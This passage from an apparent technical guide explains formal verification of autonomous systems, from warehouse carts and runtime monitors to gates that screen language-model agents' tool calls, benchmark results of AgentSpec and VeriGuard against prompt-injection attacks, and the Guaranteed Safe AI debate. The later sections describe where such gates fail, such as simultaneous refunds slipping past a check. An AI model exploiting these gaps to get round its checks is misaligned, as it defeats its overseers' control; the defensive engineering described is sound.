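In the 2025 study, the sideways position has five coarse zones, each 3.2 m wide, and the middle one extends 1.6 m to either side of the centreline. An aircraft that is 1.55 m off violates Boeing's requirement, but the model puts it in the same zone as one exactly on the line. The model is suitable for predicting whether the aircraft strays more than 8 m, which the study treats as an error, but it can't settle whether the aircraft meets Boeing's requirement.

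Measured error rates are least reliable near the edge, where they matter most, because a well-controlled aircraft is rarely there and recordings contain few images from it. If a test set has only 20 such images and the network gets all of them right, its true error rate near the edge could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Errors in consecutive frames are also rarely independent, which can change the result by many orders of magnitude. The rates apply only to conditions like those in the recordings, so test images taken only in summer can't establish the error rate in snow.

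### How far a person can move

Even a perfect camera would show only where people are now. The most cautious approach is to model them like the moving forklift, with a top speed and no other limit on how they move.

The cart needs up to 2.2 s to stop from 2 m/s, so a person approaching at speed V adds 2.2V to the 2.41 m the cart needs for a pallet. Somebody walking at 1.5 m/s adds 3.3 m, for a total of 5.71 m. Somebody running at 3 m/s raises the total to 9.01 m, the same as for the forklift, and a sprinter at 6 m/s raises it to 15.61 m.

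These distances make the cart nearly useless in a busy warehouse. If a worker is standing at a shelf 1 m away and might walk towards the cart at 1.5 m/s, the cart may accelerate only while it is moving at less than about 0.37 m/s. Slowing to 1 m/s cuts the distance the cart needs from 5.71 m to 2.51 m. People the cart can't see restrict it just as much. If a rack hides the entrance to a side aisle, the cart has to assume that somebody behind the corner is about to step out.

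The top speed is itself only an assumption. A worker who falls off a ladder or rides a pallet truck may exceed it.

### Assuming reasonable behaviour

A driver on a motorway can't plan for the worst that other drivers might do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving technology company Mobileye give the example of a car surrounded by other cars. It can't prevent all of them from hitting it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. The researchers propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that aims to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident.

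RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the vehicle in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is the braking it guarantees afterwards. B is the hardest braking it expects from the vehicle in front.

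The first three terms are the cart's stopping distance. The last term is the distance the front vehicle still covers while braking, and subtracting it allows the shorter gaps that normal traffic needs. Suppose the cart follows another cart, both are moving at 2 m/s, and the one in front never brakes harder than B = 2 m/s². The cart then needs a gap of 2.41 − 1 = 1.41 m. If B were infinite, the front cart could stop instantly, and the cart behind would have to keep 2.41 m away, as it would from a stationary pallet.

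When the gap becomes unsafe, it is just large enough for the worst permitted case, and the rear vehicle has to begin braking within the response time. The two vehicles therefore can't touch before they stop or the gap is safe again. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

On a road where all lanes are parallel, an automated car can apply the rules to each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest resulting limit. This works only if the definitions are chosen carefully. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

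Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everybody on such a road follows the rules. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proof constrains all traffic participants, not only the automated vehicle. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in verifying RSS formally, treats vehicles travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions as separate problems. It assumes that a vehicle stops completely before changing from one situation to the other.

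### Objections to reasonable behaviour

One objection is that accidents often happen because somebody behaved unreasonably. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, explicitly excludes the possibility that a comet stops the vehicle in front instantly. But a vehicle can also stop almost instantly by running into something. If the front cart hits a steel post when the second cart is 1.41 m behind and has just begun to accelerate, the second cart hits the first at about 1.4 m/s, even though it obeyed the formula.

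Defenders of RSS reply that any usable rule has to exclude something. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that human drivers make assumptions about other vehicles all the time, and that an automated vehicle has to do the same. If another vehicle breaks those assumptions, the fifth rule still requires the car to take evasive action.

That reply is only partly convincing, because the evasive action comes with a weaker guarantee. The car plans it by assuming that the other vehicle will keep its present acceleration until it stops, or keep its present speed if it isn't accelerating. The plan therefore covers only one predicted course of events, whereas the safe gap covers every permitted course. The rule also doesn't apply if every evasive action would violate the car's duties towards somebody else.

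Another objection is that the rear car can't know how hard the car in front can brake, which depends on its tyres, its load and the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and note that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B. A high B makes such cases rare but leads to extremely defensive driving, so they want regulators to choose reasonable values. That would settle who is responsible for a collision, but it wouldn't change how hard cars actually brake.

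IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, partly addresses this problem by listing the kinds of behaviour for which a safety model must state assumptions in common traffic situations, such as how hard the vehicle in front may brake. It doesn't require RSS or set numerical limits, so two companies can both follow it while using different values of B. A regulator can at least ask each company for its value.

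RSS also relies on the car's sensors to locate everybody around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensors. Their design has at least two independent systems that can detect any object. If each fails dangerously once in about 30,000 hours, both fail together in roughly one hour in a billion. This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, but heavy rain can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

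People's behavior can be learned from recordings instead of assumed, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a good argument against relying on this. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software almost perfectly, and then a new version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not represent that confusion, since it could predict the old version's accident rate without it. Its accuracy on the old version is therefore no evidence about its accuracy on the new one. The same applies to any model of people fitted to their reactions to a particular machine.

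### Which assumptions researchers write down

If cameras and people are the hardest part of the environment model, papers should be explicit about them. Li and colleagues examined this in their survey of 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. They gave the 423 assumptions in these papers 637 tags, since one assumption can concern several things.

| Category | Share of tags | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations are accurate enough, or the network's output changes smoothly |
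| External constraints | 19.0% | How other agents and people behave, which faults occur, or whether a simulator is reliable |
| Physical | 18.7% | Where the system starts, what the motors can do, or how often the software runs |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | How noisy a sensor is, or how reliably a network detects objects |

Perception assumptions were also less common for safety guarantees than for guarantees of performance or feasibility. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers leave the link between perception and safety implicit.

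The figures support that conclusion only weakly. A paper about a system without a camera needs no perception assumption, and the survey doesn't give the relevant number, the share of camera-based papers that lack one. Li and colleagues also warn that the largest tag, "system abstraction" (35.5% of the total), may include assumptions about sensing and perception. Their search terms probably favoured papers on modelling and verification. They also excluded research on human-machine interaction, which partly explains the small number of assumptions about human behaviour.

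The counts don't reflect importance either. A proof may depend more on the single assumption that the detector finds every pedestrian than on ten assumptions about the equations of motion. The survey does show that, in this collection, explicit statements about sensing and perception are rare compared with statements about models.

Li and colleagues recommend that papers state limits on noise, delays and missed detections, and report how the result changes when those limits change. They cite as a good example a safety proof that allows at most k missing measurements in any m consecutive ones. For the cart, the limit could be two missing scans in any ten consecutive scans. If the two missing scans are consecutive and the cart continues with its last decision, the time between usable scans rises from 0.1 s to 0.3 s, and the distance it needs for a pallet rises from 2.41 m to 3.29 m.

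## Monitoring the assumptions while the system runs

A limit such as "at most two missing scans in any ten" is easy to check while the cart drives. A program called a runtime monitor counts the missing scans among the last ten and stops the cart if there are three. It checks only the current run, but it uses events from the real warehouse instead of a model.

### From a formula to a monitor

A tool can turn a temporal-logic formula into a monitor by building an automaton that reads events as they occur. The automaton for "the cart never accelerates while a pallet is near" has two states, "no violation yet" and "violated". At each decision, it checks whether a pallet is near and whether the cart is accelerating. If both are true, it moves to "violated" and stays there.

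The first state gives only a provisional verdict, since the next event may still break the requirement. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses four verdicts: true, false, true so far and false so far. If every order must lead to a delivery, the verdict is "false so far" while any order is undelivered. Because this is a liveness requirement, the monitor can't raise an alarm while the cart is running unless the engineers add a deadline.

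### Monitoring the requirement is usually too late

Monitoring the requirement itself detects a violation too late, because "the gap is above zero" becomes false only when the cart hits the pallet. Software can sometimes suspend a program after an error and recover, but Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a physical system can't go back and try something else.

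Monitoring the invariant from the proof isn't enough either. In the earlier collision on the wet floor, the brakes slowed the cart at only 0.7 m/s². The invariant became false almost as soon as the cart started braking, but by then the collision was unavoidable.

Monitoring the assumption about the brakes can give a much earlier warning. Suppose the cart had stopped at the loading bay a minute before, on an equally wet floor with nothing in its way. In the first 0.1 s of braking, its speed would have fallen from 2 m/s to 1.93 m/s, although the proof assumes that it falls to 1.9 m/s or less. The cart would still have satisfied its requirement, but the monitor could already have reported that the proof no longer applied. The cart could then have limited its speed to 1.67 m/s, at which the 2.41 m threshold is safe even on the wet floor.

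Sensor noise forces a compromise between false alarms, missed violations and delay. Suppose each speed reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s. The monitor calculates the cart's deceleration from two readings and raises an alarm if the result is below 1 m/s². The table compares a dry floor, where the cart's true deceleration is 1.2 m/s², with the wet floor.

| Time between the readings | False alarms per check, dry floor | Missed violations per check, wet floor | Distance covered from 2 m/s, wet floor |
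|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 7.9% | 1.7% | 0.20 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.23% | 0.001% | 0.39 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.001% | below one in a billion | 0.57 m |

With readings 0.1 s apart, a normal stop would cause about one false alarm. Waiting 0.3 s nearly eliminates false alarms, and the delay is harmless if the aisle is clear. These figures are based on the assumption that errors in the readings are independent and normally distributed. Waiting wouldn't reduce the errors from a badly calibrated speed sensor.

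### Deriving the monitor from the proof

The cart's proof clearly depends on its brakes, but a proof about a larger system may have assumptions that nobody thinks to monitor. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the monitor from the verified model instead of relying on someone to identify the assumptions. The derivation starts from the statement that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one. If this is false, the real system has done something the model doesn't allow.

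A computer can't easily evaluate that statement while the system is running, because it contains loops and differential equations. The theorem prover therefore converts it in advance into ordinary arithmetic, and proves that whenever the arithmetic condition holds, so does the original statement. For a cart that brakes from speed v to speed v⁺ in t seconds, part of the condition is

v⁺ = v − bt and 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

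This would raise an alarm even when the brakes worked better than expected, because in the hybrid program the cart brakes at exactly b. The engineers have to change the model to permit braking at b or harder, which gives v⁺ ≤ v − bt. They also need to allow for measurement errors.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. The model monitor makes the comparison just described. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors. If a neural network outputs a command to accelerate with a pallet 2.3 m ahead, the monitor discards it and the cart brakes, so the bad command never has a physical effect.

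The model monitor can only detect a deviation after it has happened. The prediction monitor is meant to compensate for this by checking whether the current command could lead to an unsafe state before the next decision if the motion deviates from the model by up to a stated amount. Mitsch and Platzer stress that no guarantee is possible without such a limit. The limit must also apply to the fallback action. If the floor stays wet, emergency braking is weak too, so the proof that it works must assume a deceleration of 0.7 m/s².

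### Checking an agent's environment model

Dennis and colleagues have a similar method for agents that make decisions based on beliefs. One such agent is the cruise control whose proof they shortened by assuming, among other things, that drivers accelerate only when it is safe.

In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues write the assumptions once, as a description of the permitted sequences of events. One tool turns this description into the environment for model checking and another turns it into a monitor, so the monitor checks the same assumptions that the proof used. Dennis reports in *Verifying autonomous systems* that the monitor correctly reported a violation in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time.

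If an alarm occurs during testing, the developers need to revise the assumption and repeat the proof. For alarms after deployment, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or a fail-safe system, or reasoning again about whether the system is still safe. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) applies the same idea to a simulated Mars rover, monitoring a constraint assumed in a proof about the rover's software.

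The cruise control's monitor reads the statements the agent receives, such as "safe", not the road. If the sensors wrongly report that accelerating is safe, the report is still a permitted event, so the monitor raises no alarm.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the machine and a simple, verified one takes over when necessary. The complex controller can be an unverified neural network. The Boeing 777 works similarly, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller is highly optimised, while a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within that design's limits.

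Switching to the simple controller is safe only if that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states in which it can do so recoverable. A common switching rule shrinks the set of recoverable states by the most the state can change before the next decision.

The cart's braking rule has this form. At 2 m/s, the recoverable states are those with more than 2 m to the nearest pallet, and the rule adds a 0.41 m margin. A complex controller can therefore drive the cart without restriction while the gap is larger than 2.41 m, and only the switch and the braking need a safety proof.

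The system also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. Suppose the fallback starts braking 2.40 m from a pallet. After 0.1 s, the cart is moving at 1.9 m/s with 2.205 m left and needs only 2.195 m, so the complex controller could take over and accelerate again. Switching back and forth this way is safe but makes the ride jerky. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), control returns to the complex controller only when the system is both safe and stable.

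For complicated machines, it can be hard to calculate the recoverable states or verify the backup controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, instead check the backup's planned commands during operation. If a new plan fails the check, the system carries out the last one that passed. They used this method to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft whose neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method requires more computation during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off between computation and caution across current switching methods.

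Simplex protects against a bad controller, but not against a false assumption that the verified backup controller also relies on. On the wet floor, the backup would take control 2.41 m from the pallet and might still hit it. The designers also need a monitor for the braking assumption.

### Blocking individual actions

A shield blocks a learned controller's unsafe actions and leaves its other actions unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an algorithm that builds a shield from a temporal-logic requirement and a simplified model of the environment. The shield doesn't depend on how the controller learns, so the same shield can protect different controllers. In most of the paper's experiments, shielding also made learning more effective.

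A shield has to account for more than the next step. In the earlier counterexample with a pallet 2.05 m away, accelerating was harmless at first but made the collision unavoidable. The algorithm has to find every state from which the environment can force a violation, and block actions that could lead to such a state. As with Simplex, a safe action must still exist when the shield intervenes.

The shield is only as reliable as its environment model. If the model is built on the assumption that pallets don't move, the shield will let the cart drive at 2 m/s towards a forklift 3 m away.

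### Grasping space debris

Farrell and colleagues combined proof and monitoring on a robotic arm for catching spent rocket motors in orbit. The software was almost complete when they began. They wrote 20 requirements in FRET, then proved five with Dafny, a language and tool for proving properties of code. They generated monitors for eight with ROSMonitoring, which intercepts messages between the parts of a robot's software.

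The Dafny proof covers how the software filters the camera data and chooses where to grip. It applies to a Dafny version of the algorithm with simplified replacements for library functions, not to the Python program that runs the arm. It also assumes that the camera supplies at least one point, and one of the monitors checks this.

At least one of the proved requirements is too weak. The English version requires the software to generate several candidate grasps, but the formal version requires only that the number of candidates be zero or more, which is true of any program.

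The monitors were more revealing, because two requirements that had held in simulation failed on the physical testbed:

- The gripper had to apply a force of 180 N. This is its maximum, and the hardware couldn't always reach it. The researchers changed the requirement to 100–180 N after experiments.
- The arm had to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 m. A safety mode on the real arm allowed only a shorter pull, so they lowered the minimum to 0.2 m. (The paper gives these distances in metres in one place and in centimetres in another.)

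Both alarms were correct, but the fix was to change the requirements rather than the robot. That is reasonable if the lower force still holds the target. A monitor that compares numbers can't determine whether it does.

The researchers also injected one fault by reducing the grip to 40 N. The target slipped out while the arm was pulling it, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations. Detecting a single fault is weak evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%.

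The monitors read log files after each run, so they couldn't have prevented the loss of grip. Even a live monitor might have had little time to react, because the log shows the loss of contact right after the low force. A robot that waits for the gripper to confirm at least 100 N before pulling would avoid the problem.

### What a monitor can't do

A monitor can't directly check a quantity that no sensor measures, but it can sometimes infer it from other measurements. The cart has no sensor for grip, so its monitor infers grip from how quickly the cart slows down. This fails if the cart measures speed by counting wheel turns and the wheels lock on oil, because the monitor then overestimates grip while the cart is still sliding. An accelerometer would reveal the error. In the 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer extend ModelPlex to such inferences, but the model still has to describe how the unmeasured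 quantity affects the measured ones.

Probabilities are difficult to monitor because a few events are not enough to estimate them accurately. Suppose a proof assumes that people step into the aisle on 0.3% of trips, and the true rate is twice that. There is a 55% chance that nobody steps out in the first 100 trips. Over 1,000 trips, the expected number of events is three under the assumption and six at the true rate. If the engineers set the alarm to go off at seven events, to keep the chance of a false alarm near 3%, they would miss the doubled rate about 61% of the time.

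A correct warning can also come too late to help. On a wet floor, where the cart brakes at only 0.7 m/s², it needs 2.86 m to stop from 2 m/s. If it detects the wet floor only when it brakes for a pallet 2.5 m away, it will hit the pallet. The cart could test the floor earlier by braking briefly at the start of every aisle, but that tests only the floor under its wheels, and there may be a puddle further along. Where the floor is untested, the cart's safe distance has to be based on the wet-floor braking rate.

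## Applying the method to language model agents

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. For example, an online shop's agent might handle a complaint by reading the customer's message, looking up the order in a database and calling a payment service to send a refund.

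Much of this agent's environment is easier to specify than a warehouse floor. Engineers designed these parts, so other engineers can describe them exactly. A refund call has named fields with fixed types, such as an order number and an amount. The database has a documented structure, and access rules determine which records the agent may read.

The language model is harder to verify because it has far more weights than the networks that verifiers can handle. Another obstacle is that the instruction "Refund customers who deserve it" has no formal definition, and neither does a customer's request "I want my money back for the broken one" when the order contained two mugs. The wider effects of an action are just as hard to specify. The mail server handles an apology to a customer as a string of characters, but the customer may publish it or use it in court.

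### Verifying a gate instead of the model

Engineers usually verify a language model agent without assuming anything about the language model. They put a small program, here called the gate, between the model and its tools. The gate receives every proposed action and passes it on or blocks it. The engineers then prove that the requirement holds whatever the model proposes.

This moves the language model out of the system model and into the environment model, where it may propose any action at any time. An equally permissive environment model was useless for the cart, because obstacles could appear anywhere and the cart could avoid them only by never moving. The permissive model works here because the gate can refuse a proposed action before it has any effect.

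The design resembles the shields and Simplex controllers used on physical machines, but the fallback is usually simpler. A cart at 2 m/s needs 2 m to stop, while a software agent can often just wait, since something like a bank balance won't change in the meantime. But if the agent has cancelled an order and the gate then refuses the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money.

The proof assumes that every action passes through the gate and that the gate's information is correct. It establishes only safety, which a gate that refuses every action would also satisfy.

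### A refund agent

Suppose the shop's rule is that refunds on an order never exceed the price paid. Let P be the price, R the amount already refunded and a the amount requested. The gate approves a request if

a > 0 and R + a ≤ P.

Suppose a customer paid 80 and has already received 50 in refunds. The gate refuses a request for another 40, however persuasive the customer's message, because total refunds would reach 90, more than the customer paid.

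The proof uses the invariant R ≤ P. It holds at the start, when R = 0, and after each approved refund, because the gate has just checked that R + a ≤ P. The condition a > 0 is easy to forget. Without it, a solver would return a counterexample in which a refund of −40 lowers the recorded total from 50 to 10, and the gate then approves a refund of 70. If the payment service ignores negative amounts, the customer receives 120 in total.

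Now suppose two requests for 30 arrive at the same moment, perhaps because the customer used both email and chat, and two copies of the agent handle them. Each copy of the gate reads R = 50, calculates a total of 80 and approves the request. The service pays both, and the customer has received 110. The proof is still correct for its model, in which the environment sends requests one at a time and checking and paying form a single step.

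A more detailed model exposes the fault. If each request consists of two steps, "read and check" and "pay and record", two requests can interleave in six orders, four of which bring the total to 110. A model checker would find one of these four immediately. The fault might not show up in the shop's accounts, because if each copy records the total it calculated, the database shows 80.

The fix is for the database to check and update R in one indivisible operation before any payment. The second request then fails because R is 80. But if the confirmation of a payment is lost and the software resends the payment, the customer again receives 110 unless the payment service recognises duplicates.

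Engineers can find such omissions by reading documentation, but they could not find oil on a warehouse floor that way. Even a complete description of the database, however, would not show whether the customer deserved a refund. An agent that refunds the full price to everyone who asks satisfies the rule.

### Policies that a solver can analyse

Engineers can write a gate's rules in an ordinary programming language or in one designed for analysis, such as Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a given user on a given resource, under stated conditions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) lists Cedar as a formally verified language for authorising actions at run time. Because Cedar has no loops, a solver can check a policy for all possible requests at once and determine, for example, whether it would ever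 permit a refund above the purchase price.

Cedar decides each request separately, using the data supplied with it. Analyzing the policy would therefore not reveal the problem with simultaneous refunds, which arises between the decision and the database update.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a language model writes the policies from the agent's instructions, the definitions of its tools and the organisation's policy documents. An ordinary program derives a schema of the available actions and their fields from the tool definitions. A loop of generation and criticism then improves the policies until they reach a quality threshold. Checking a policy against the schema can catch a reference to a nonexistent field, but it would not catch a refund limit of 800 that should have been 80.

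*AutoCedar* (2026) addresses this weakness by checking generated policies against a reviewed plan with a target for each requirement. It notes that an earlier system checked policies only for generic properties, such as validity and conflicts between rules. AutoCedar also keeps a trace from each sentence of the original text to the checks and rules based on it, so a reviewer can compare "never more than the price paid" with the corresponding formula without reading the whole policy.

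### Tests of AgentSpec and VeriGuard

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. Before any bank transfer, for example, one rule checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. The software enforces the rules while the agent runs, but nobody proves anything about them.

The researchers gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. In two categories, none of the code contained the relevant flaw. Excluding those categories raises the share to 91%, which fits the "over 90%" in the paper's abstract. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category for side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing. The researchers judged 17% of all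 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

They also tested a household robot agent on ten kinds of hazardous task. Without the rules, it completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category, and with them it completed none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results show that the language can express suitable rules, but not how well a team would anticipate risks it hadn't seen. In a second experiment, which is more informative on this point, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a sample of the cases, and the researchers tested them on the rest. Its rules stopped 87% of the risky code but caught only 71% of the robot's hazards.

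VeriGuard adds a proof. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a safety request in plain English and proceed as follows:

1. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, together with formal conditions that the function must meet.
2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading.
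3. It generates tests and revises the function until they pass.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the language model uses the error report to try again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The researchers tested this on Agent Security Bench, which exposes ten agents to four kinds of attack, such as instructions hidden in data the agent reads. The table gives averages over the four kinds for two of the models.

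| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks that succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4: attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 56.7% | 49.9% | 89.0% |
| A language model judges compliance directly | 0% | 51.5% | 0% | 68.3% |
| VeriGuard | 0% | 67.3% | 0% | 85.1% |

A second language model with no proof also stopped every attack, so VeriGuard's advantage is that it lets the agent finish more tasks. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers added VeriGuard's steps one by one. The first draft of the function cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before they added Nagini. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that the proof improves security, and it could hardly do so, because a proof is meant to cover inputs that a benchmark lacks.

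The response to a refusal made a larger difference. Ending the whole task stopped all attacks, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had violated and asking for a new plan preserved most tasks but let 11.9% of attacks succeed. Sending that message and also blocking the offending tool call stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks.

Another gap in the proof is that it covers the function only for given inputs, which a language model supplies by reading the agent's text. The prompt for writing policies includes an example of an email to two people, one identified by address and the other only by name. The expected output contains an address for each, so a rule about permitted addresses would be checking one that the language model had made up.

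On a benchmark of web tasks with forbidden actions, the GPT-4o version of VeriGuard missed 1% of the violations, and about 9% of its refusals were mistaken. Such errors must come from outside the proof, because a formal condition didn't express the rule, the language model misread an input, or VeriGuard ran out of attempts before Nagini verified the code. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user checking the conditions by hand. The refund gate avoids misread inputs if it takes the amount from the payment call and the price from the database, because no language model then has to interpret either.

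### Guaranteed Safe AI

A gate of this kind enforces rules about particular tools. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want comparable guarantees for AI systems with general intelligence and a high degree of autonomy, whose actions could affect almost anything. Their proposal has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
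- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof certificate, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The world model and the specification correspond to the environment model E and the requirement Φ of ordinary verification, on a much larger scale. The guarantee can be probabilistic. For a machine that makes DNA to order, for example, the aim would be to prove that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. The world model could range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to a model that experts have audited, to one formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.

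Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this approach is necessary for AI safety and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made at least as strong a claim in the title of an earlier paper, which calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

The argument for requiring a proof is that a single untested situation could lead to a catastrophe. A proof may also fail to cover that situation if the world model leaves it out, so the proposal depends on whether anybody can write an adequate world model.

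### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can model the environment precisely enough in the near term to verify safety against the threats that matter most. He writes that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

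Such a model would also need data about its starting state. Researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Even a perfect proof might not describe the machine in use. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't check that it is the system in the proof.

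In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the proposals about DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One reply is that the critics attack a broader claim than the proposals make. A comment on Dickson's article points out that Tegmark and Omohundro give examples like a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This requires checking sequences against a list of forbidden ones, without simulating a body. The reply is a good one for the listed pathogens, but it doesn't address harmful sequences that nobody has listed, which are what worry people most about AI-designed biology.

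Dickson also says the proposal's supporters hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé objects that the specification may itself contain probabilities, so the aim is to bound the risk. The correction is fair, but a bound also requires a world model, and the wrong model can make the bound wrong by many orders of magnitude, as with the cart's person detector.

Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He adds that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary experience. Another participant answers that nobody could use that theory to predict the details of how water freezes without having measured real water. Engineers use models at many levels, and often connect them by experiment instead of proof.

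Designing for verifiability works well for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions. The program's effects on everything else are much harder to verify. A commenter in the same discussion asks how one could prove that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof would need a model of that server, including the bug. The environment in this example is entirely software, and one that included people and biology would be even harder to model.

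A world model can be imprecise as long as it includes everything that might happen. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach for AI systems that may no longer be safe to talk to directly because they might model and exploit human psychology. One of its critics asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The simplest is that a person may do anything after reading a message. This is sound, but almost no message could be proved harmless under it.

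The two sides disagree less about software. Dickson wants developers to keep verifying code, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours AI that produces verified software, and Omohundro says he focuses on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. Omohundro also cites experts who expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and he believes this will make safety applications possible. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will soon help enough with models and specifications, so better theorem proving doesn't resolve his objection. On the evidence so far, that objection applies to AI systems that deal freely with people but mostly doesn't apply to a gate around a documented set of tools.

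### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it. According to Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the original 2024 plan aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

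In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the programme's planned research effort to train specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. In 2026 it also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that involve physical systems. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as the programme's director, and he remains an adviser.

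Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, putting cybersecurity first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, worth £22 million in total, that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI, not because world models are hard to write, so the change isn't a concession to Dickson. But its funding has moved towards software, where exact models are easiest to write. Some work on physical systems continues, including a project on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. The programme may also take up energy and transport later. For now, it is unlikely to show whether anybody can write a world model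 for a general-purpose AI.

Its new plan also puts more emphasis on human review. As AI agents produce more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people examine them. For the refund gate, such a tool would have to alert the reviewer to the assumption that requests arrive one at a time.

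## Combining the results and judging a claim that a system is verified

A team that verifies a system in parts gets separate results. For the cart, these might be a proof about the braking rule, a guarantee for the person detector and a timing analysis of the software. Together they demonstrate the cart's safety only if each result establishes the assumptions behind the next.

### Matching guarantees to assumptions

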